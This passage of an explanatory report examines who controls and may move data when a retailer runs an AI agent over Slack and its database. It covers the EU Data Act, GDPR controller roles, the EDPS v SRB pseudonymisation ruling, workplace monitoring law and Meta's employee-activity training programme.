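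If the retailer is based in Ireland and wants to leave Slack, the contract can require no more than two months' notice. Slack then normally has 30 days to help move the data, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. The retailer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, after which Slack has to erase it. Until 12 January 2027, a vendor may charge no more than what the switch costs it, and after that date it may charge nothing.

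The Act lets customers take the data they put into the service, what the service produced for them, and the metadata their use generated. An agent's transcripts and memory notes should qualify, which would settle some of the questions the contracts leave open. But the Act excludes anything protected as the vendor's intellectual property or trade secrets. Salesforce could use this exception to keep a ranking model, and perhaps embeddings if their format revealed how its search works. The vendor has to list these exclusions in the contract, so the retailer can read them before it signs.

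The Act also limits unfair terms that one business imposes on another without real negotiation. For example, it presumes a term is unfair if the term stops a company from getting a copy of data the company provided or generated. A large vendor's standard terms are an obvious example of imposed terms, but the rule covers them only if the customer tried to negotiate them.

These rights are strongest when a customer leaves. The retailer would get its messages in a machine-readable file, but not a working copy of Slack with its search, workflows and connected apps. The vendor may also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, because such a penalty doesn't count as a switching charge under the Act.

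The Act gives weaker rights to a customer that wants to keep Slack and use Glean as well than to one that wants to leave Slack. It extends some of the switching duties, including the duty to provide open interfaces, to services that a customer uses in parallel, and allows the vendor to charge only its costs for transferring data between them. The retailer could argue that this entitles Glean to better access than live search, and that a fee for each agent's call is a charge for transferring data. Slack could answer that live search is already an open interface, and Salesforce could answer that the fee is for using its platform. The Act's wording doesn't clearly favour either side, and a company with 200 employees is unlikely to pay for the lawsuit that would settle the question.

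### Who can read, move, delete or withhold the retailer's data?

The retailer's practical control varies with where the data is:

| Data | Who can read it | Who can move it | Who can delete it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | The retailer, and possibly its hosting company | The retailer, with standard PostgreSQL tools | The retailer | The hosting company, by suspending the account |
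| Slack messages | Employees, Slack and approved apps | The retailer, by export or its own app; other vendors only within Slack's limits | The retailer | Slack, by cutting off an app or the whole workspace |
| Claude Tag transcripts and memory | The retailer's administrators, and Anthropic under its terms | The retailer, as far as its plan and the Data Act allow | The retailer for a whole channel, or Anthropic on request | Anthropic |
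| Models Salesforce trained on many customers' data | Salesforce | Salesforce | Salesforce | Salesforce |

The AI provider has less power over the original data than many companies fear. If Anthropic closed the retailer's account tomorrow, the retailer would lose its transcripts and the agent's notes, but the refund records would still be in the database and the messages would still be in Slack. The retailer could connect another company's agent within days.

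Slack could do more damage, because the retailer has no other complete copy of its conversations. If Slack lowered a rate limit or withdrew an interface, employees could still read every message, but the agent would lose access to the warehouse thread about the loose lids. The database is the easiest to move because many companies offer PostgreSQL hosting.

A regular export of the chat archive would reduce this dependence, though exporting private channels and direct messages requires more than a basic Slack plan. The export would be another copy of everything the retailer's employees have written, including the message about the colleague's sick leave. The retailer would have to secure it and delete from it whatever it deletes from Slack. For a company of this size, an encrypted export every few months is probably enough. It would be too old for questions about last week's refunds, but the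 retailer would still have most of its history if it had a dispute with Slack.

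## What say do employees and customers have?

The people whose words the agent reads are not parties to the contracts between the retailer, Slack and Anthropic. Aoife Brennan wanted a refund for the kettle that burned her hand, and Maeve had no reason to expect that a remark about her sick leave would reach an AI provider. If the retailer is based in Ireland, both have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever owns the data. They can ask for a copy of what the company holds about them, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and sometimes have the data deleted. But they rarely get to decide beforehand whether an agent may read it.

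### Controllers and processors

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the kettle question, the retailer is the controller because it connected the agent and chose what to use it for. Slack and Anthropic act as its processors under their business terms. Aoife can therefore send any request to the retailer, which can't refer her to Anthropic instead. The retailer also needs a contract with each processor that lets the processor handle the data only as the retailer instructs.

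A processor that starts deciding purposes for itself becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. The likely roles are:

| What happens to the data | Who chose the purpose | Provider's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers the support lead | The retailer | Processor |
| The provider keeps a transcript so that the agent can resume work | The retailer, by choosing the product | Processor |
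| The provider reviews flagged conversations to catch misuse of its models | The provider | Probably controller |
| The provider trains a model that it offers to other customers | The provider | Probably controller |
| An employee pastes refund notes into a personal account | The provider, for whatever it does under its consumer terms | Controller for those uses |

Slack's terms are a difficult case because they state that customers "instruct" Salesforce to train certain models on their data unless they opt out. Under that wording, Salesforce fits the definition of a processor, but a regulator would look at who actually decided on the training, and a customer that never noticed the clause hasn't decided much. If Salesforce is a controller for this training, it needs its own legal justification, and the retailer needs one for giving Salesforce the data.

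In a January 2026 report, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, listed unclear roles among the risks of AI agents. It also warned that companies may define an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers almost any task, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use.

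The retailer may not know about all of its agents. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, describes a September survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by the research company Clutch. Sixty-four percent had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of them had succeeded. Among the builders, 73% reported that their agents had access to customer data and 49% to employee or HR data. The retailer would normally be responsible for an agent an employee built for work, but it can't tell Aoife about a use of her data it doesn't know about.

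### Old data, new questions

Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it for incompatible ones. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is, and what safeguards apply. The rule is more lenient towards statistics, as long as the company doesn't use the results to make decisions about individuals.

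Customers write return notes to explain what was wrong with a product, so reading them to find out why customers return kettles is close to the original purpose. Aoife would probably be glad that somebody read hers for that reason, but she would have good reason to object if the retailer used it to mark her as a troublesome customer.

Her address is different, because the support lead's question doesn't need it. A separate rule, data minimisation, limits a company to the data that its purpose requires. The query that fetched every column of the customers table would therefore break the GDPR, even though the question was legitimate and the model ignored the addresses.

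Messages are harder to judge because people write them for so many reasons. A colleague might have searched the warehouse thread for the cause of a product fault, and the fact that nobody checked the deliveries is ordinary business information. But Maeve's sick leave is health data, which a company may use only with an additional justification. It takes little for information to count as health data. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a web page contained health data because it mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The retailer can justify recording absences for payroll, but it would struggle to justify an agent telling 40 people about an absence to explain loose lids.

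Taken literally, this would make it hard to run any agent, or even an ordinary search box, on a chat archive, since someone always mentions an illness. Regulators haven't treated workplace search as unlawful for that reason, but the law still gives the retailer good grounds to keep the agent out of channels where such remarks are common.

Companies can rarely rely on employees' consent, because consent counts only if people can freely refuse, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Companies usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead, which requires them to weigh their own needs against the effect on the people concerned. Employees and customers can then object, and the company has to stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. But each objection covers only one person and often comes after the agent has read the data. Chat agents also have no obvious setting for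 skipping every message about a person who has objected.

### Is PERSON_17 still personal data?

A retailer that puts an anonymisation proxy in front of the model might hope that the GDPR no longer applies to what the model receives. The leading case on this question is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

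The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a summary of the ruling, sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it, without any need to examine its content or effects, because it expresses that person's thinking.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in all circumstances. If the recipient can't realistically identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
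- The duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, and depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could never work out who they were.

The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions of "personal data" and "pseudonymisation" as that regulation.

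Aoife's note remains personal data for the retailer after the proxy replaces her name with PERSON_17, because the retailer holds the lookup table. The retailer must still tell customers who receives their data, answer her requests and have a reason for using the note. Whether the note is personal data for Anthropic depends on whether Anthropic could realistically use it to identify her. The proxy left in the sentence about the bakery across from the warehouse, so identifying her might take one web search.

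The answer can also change over time. Under earlier rulings, identification counts as unrealistic if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate effort. Lermen and colleagues could name forum users for a few dollars each, which made the argument about effort much weaker. Text that was effectively anonymous for a recipient in 2020 may be personal data for the same recipient now. The retailer should sign a processor contract with Anthropic whether or not it uses a proxy.

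Regulators had taken a stricter view before the ruling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in draft guidelines from January 2025 that pseudonymised data remains personal if anyone could link it to a person using additional information, even if another party holds that information. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's finding about recipients.

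The EU's existing definition of personal data still applies, but lawmakers may change it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Member states resisted, and in October 2026 they agreed a common position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it hadn't done when White wrote. The member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the package as simplification, while Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as weakening data protection.

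### Monitoring at work

A company that has an agent reading messages about kettles can also use it to monitor the people who wrote them. In an earlier example, a manager asked for "everything relevant" about an employee and needed no new software to do so.

The main European case on reading employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A sales engineer had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use and recorded his messages for several days. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him. The Court wrote that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It held that Romania had failed to protect his private life, because its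 courts hadn't properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring, how far it went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

Under the ruling, an employer that suspects an employee of stealing customer data can still search that person's work messages if it has a clear policy and limits the search. An agent that reads two years of everyone's messages to find out who seems unhappy would be much harder to defend, even with a notice in the staff handbook.

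German employees have more power because they can act together before an employer switches the system on. Employees at any site with at least five staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule even if the employer promises not to use the technology for monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

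This right has limits. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a works council stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. With Claude Tag, the employer can open the transcripts, so the same reasoning would probably favour the works council. A German competitor of the retailer might therefore have to negotiate which channels the agent reads, and whether managers may ask it about named colleagues, before anyone could use it.

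The EU's AI Act also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. Systems meant to monitor or evaluate workers are in this category, but an agent that explains refunds normally isn't. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a law firm's high-risk system that scores staff partly on how quickly they answer email and uses the score to allocate work. Under the same guidance, a courier's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge to mistakes is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

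The kettle question resembles the courier's system, but "who in support is slowest to answer customers?" starts to resemble the law firm's. Some high-risk uses can be exempt from the rules if they have little influence on decisions, but draft Commission guidelines exclude systems that profile individuals from this exemption (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The retailer could also take on the heavier duties of an AI system's provider if it turned a general-purpose agent into a tool for rating staff.

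An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duty to inform workers, along with the other high-risk obligations, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, employees can rely on the GDPR, which already requires a company to tell people what it does with their data.

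Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission doesn't consider the content of written text biometric, so the ban wouldn't stop an employer from having an agent rate the mood of chat messages. For protection against that, employees have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

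American employees have much weaker protection. Federal law restricts intercepting messages, but its exceptions for consent and for an employer's own systems usually allow a company to read work accounts. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. An employee who dislikes what the notice describes usually has little choice but to leave. California goes further and gives employees of larger businesses rights to see and delete their data.

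A notice may also leave out where the data goes. Some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it, according to an investigation by three American universities cited in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026).

### Meta's staff as training data

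The best-documented case of an employer collecting staff activity to train AI is Meta's Model Capability Initiative. In April 2026, Meta told American employees that it would record how they used their computers. It explained that "our models need real examples" of people using computers if agents are to do everyday tasks (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta said it would use the data for nothing else.

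*Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, a Reuters report in the Daily Herald, describes internal documents showing that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Besides clicks, it captured any email or direct message sent to an American colleague, including messages sent from Europe. Meta said it was focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens showed, and that it had told staff abroad about the tool.

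Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that this breached purpose limitation, because employees had written their messages to communicate at work and feeding them into a model was incompatible with that purpose. The argument looks strong, since an employee in Dublin who asks a colleague in California about a deadline can't reasonably expect the question to train a product. According to TechSpot, Meta told Ireland's regulator that collecting EU employees' data wasn't the tool's main objective, but purpose limitation also applies to data collected as a by-product.

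Employees had little formal say in Meta's recording programme. They couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap it. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents and help build systems to replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

A failure of access control stopped the programme. Later that month, an engineer found that staff across the company could access the collected data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that the data included private conversations and information about performance. Meta found no sign of improper access but paused the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September and that participation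 would be optional if it returned. Meta hasn't disclosed whether it trained any model on the data.

In July, 26 Meta employees alleged in a lawsuit that the company had scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and had used the scores to choose whom to lay off. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026) also reports their claim that the layoffs disproportionately hit people on medical, parental or family leave. Meta says that people make its workforce decisions (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The allegations are unproven, but they show why employees may distrust a company's promise about how it will use recordings of their work. Employees can't check the promise, and the same recordings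 could serve the promised purpose or another one.

### Asking for data in an agent's memory

Under the GDPR, Aoife can ask the retailer for a copy of her personal data, where it came from and who has received it. The retailer normally has a month to reply. It can export her order history in minutes, but the agent's transcript and memory are harder to search. A search for her name would miss a note that is plainly about her, such as "the bakery owner near the warehouse may sue". The retailer could ask the agent to find everything that refers to her, but would have to check the result, because the agent might miss a note or attribute someone else's complaint to her.

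Conclusions about a person count as personal data too. If the agent noted that Aoife had probably overfilled the kettle, she could demand to see the note and have it corrected if it was wrong. Few customers would think to ask, since they don't know that an agent takes notes about them. Maeve, as an employee, could make the same request. The retailer would have to search the chat archive for messages about her and hide private details about colleagues who appear in them. This can take days.

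Aoife has no absolute right to erasure. The retailer can keep her invoice for tax purposes, and it can keep evidence about the burn while she might still sue. Keeping her phone number in the agent's memory would be much harder to justify. When the retailer erases data, it must tell the companies it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The lack of a control for deleting a single Claude Tag transcript is a legal problem for the retailer, because its duty to Aoife doesn't depend on what its vendor's software can do.

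Meta's tool shows how a company can make these rights hard to use. Meta told staff that it had "dissociated" the recordings from identifying employee information and so couldn't look up or delete one person's data. The GDPR relaxes access and erasure rights when a controller really can't tell whose data it holds. But a recorded email usually contains its sender's name, so removing an employee number from the file doesn't make it anonymous, and people can supply details to help the company find their data.

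If a company has already trained a model on someone's messages, deleting the originals leaves the model unchanged. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that such a model isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to assess each one. An employee who objects before training starts is therefore in a much better position than one who finds out afterwards.

### Trust and candour

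Employers have good reasons to let agents read company messages. Staff write these messages on company systems during working hours, mostly about the company's business. Security teams need to search them after a security breach. An agent that finds an answer in an old thread saves colleagues from answering the same question again. In the kettle case, customers benefit too, because an agent that connects a burned hand with a faulty batch may prevent another injury.

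Employees worry more about not knowing who will read their messages, and for what purpose, than about any single answer. If the manager learns that the agent repeated the remark about Maeve, the next such remark may go into a private WhatsApp group. The warehouse staff might start posting their complaints about loose lids there too. The retailer would then have less control over its data, and its agent would have less to read.

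Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports the advice of Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics. Granger distinguishes listening, which a company discloses and reports only as overall themes, from monitoring, which is often secret and punishes individuals. He warns that a company that listens without explaining itself loses trust at once and needs years to rebuild it. Qualtrics sells software for gathering employees' views, so it benefits if people see listening as more acceptable than monitoring. The distinction is also harder to maintain with an AI agent, because a manager who asks it for overall themes can later ask for the names behind them.

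Research on monitoring in general supports some of these worries. A meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring (Ravid et al., 2023), covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 participants, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance and found that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was more open and less invasive. In a field experiment at a Chinese phone factory (Bernstein, 2012), output rose by 10–15% on production lines that had curtains put around them. Workers had been hiding useful shortcuts from their supervisors, and behind the curtains they could use them freely.

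Neither study involved agents that read messages, and an agent that answers questions about refunds is less intrusive than a supervisor counting keystrokes. There is little data on how much employees change what they write when an agent joins their channel. The retailer could get a rough idea from message counts alone, by comparing how much its staff post in public and private channels before and after the agent joins.

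The company could also give employees more say than Irish law requires. Before connecting the agent, it could publish the list of channels the agent reads, let each team ask to remove one, and bar managers from using the agent to assess individuals. The software should enforce the last rule as far as possible, for example by keeping the agent's transcripts away from line managers, because employees have no way to check whether a promise is being kept.
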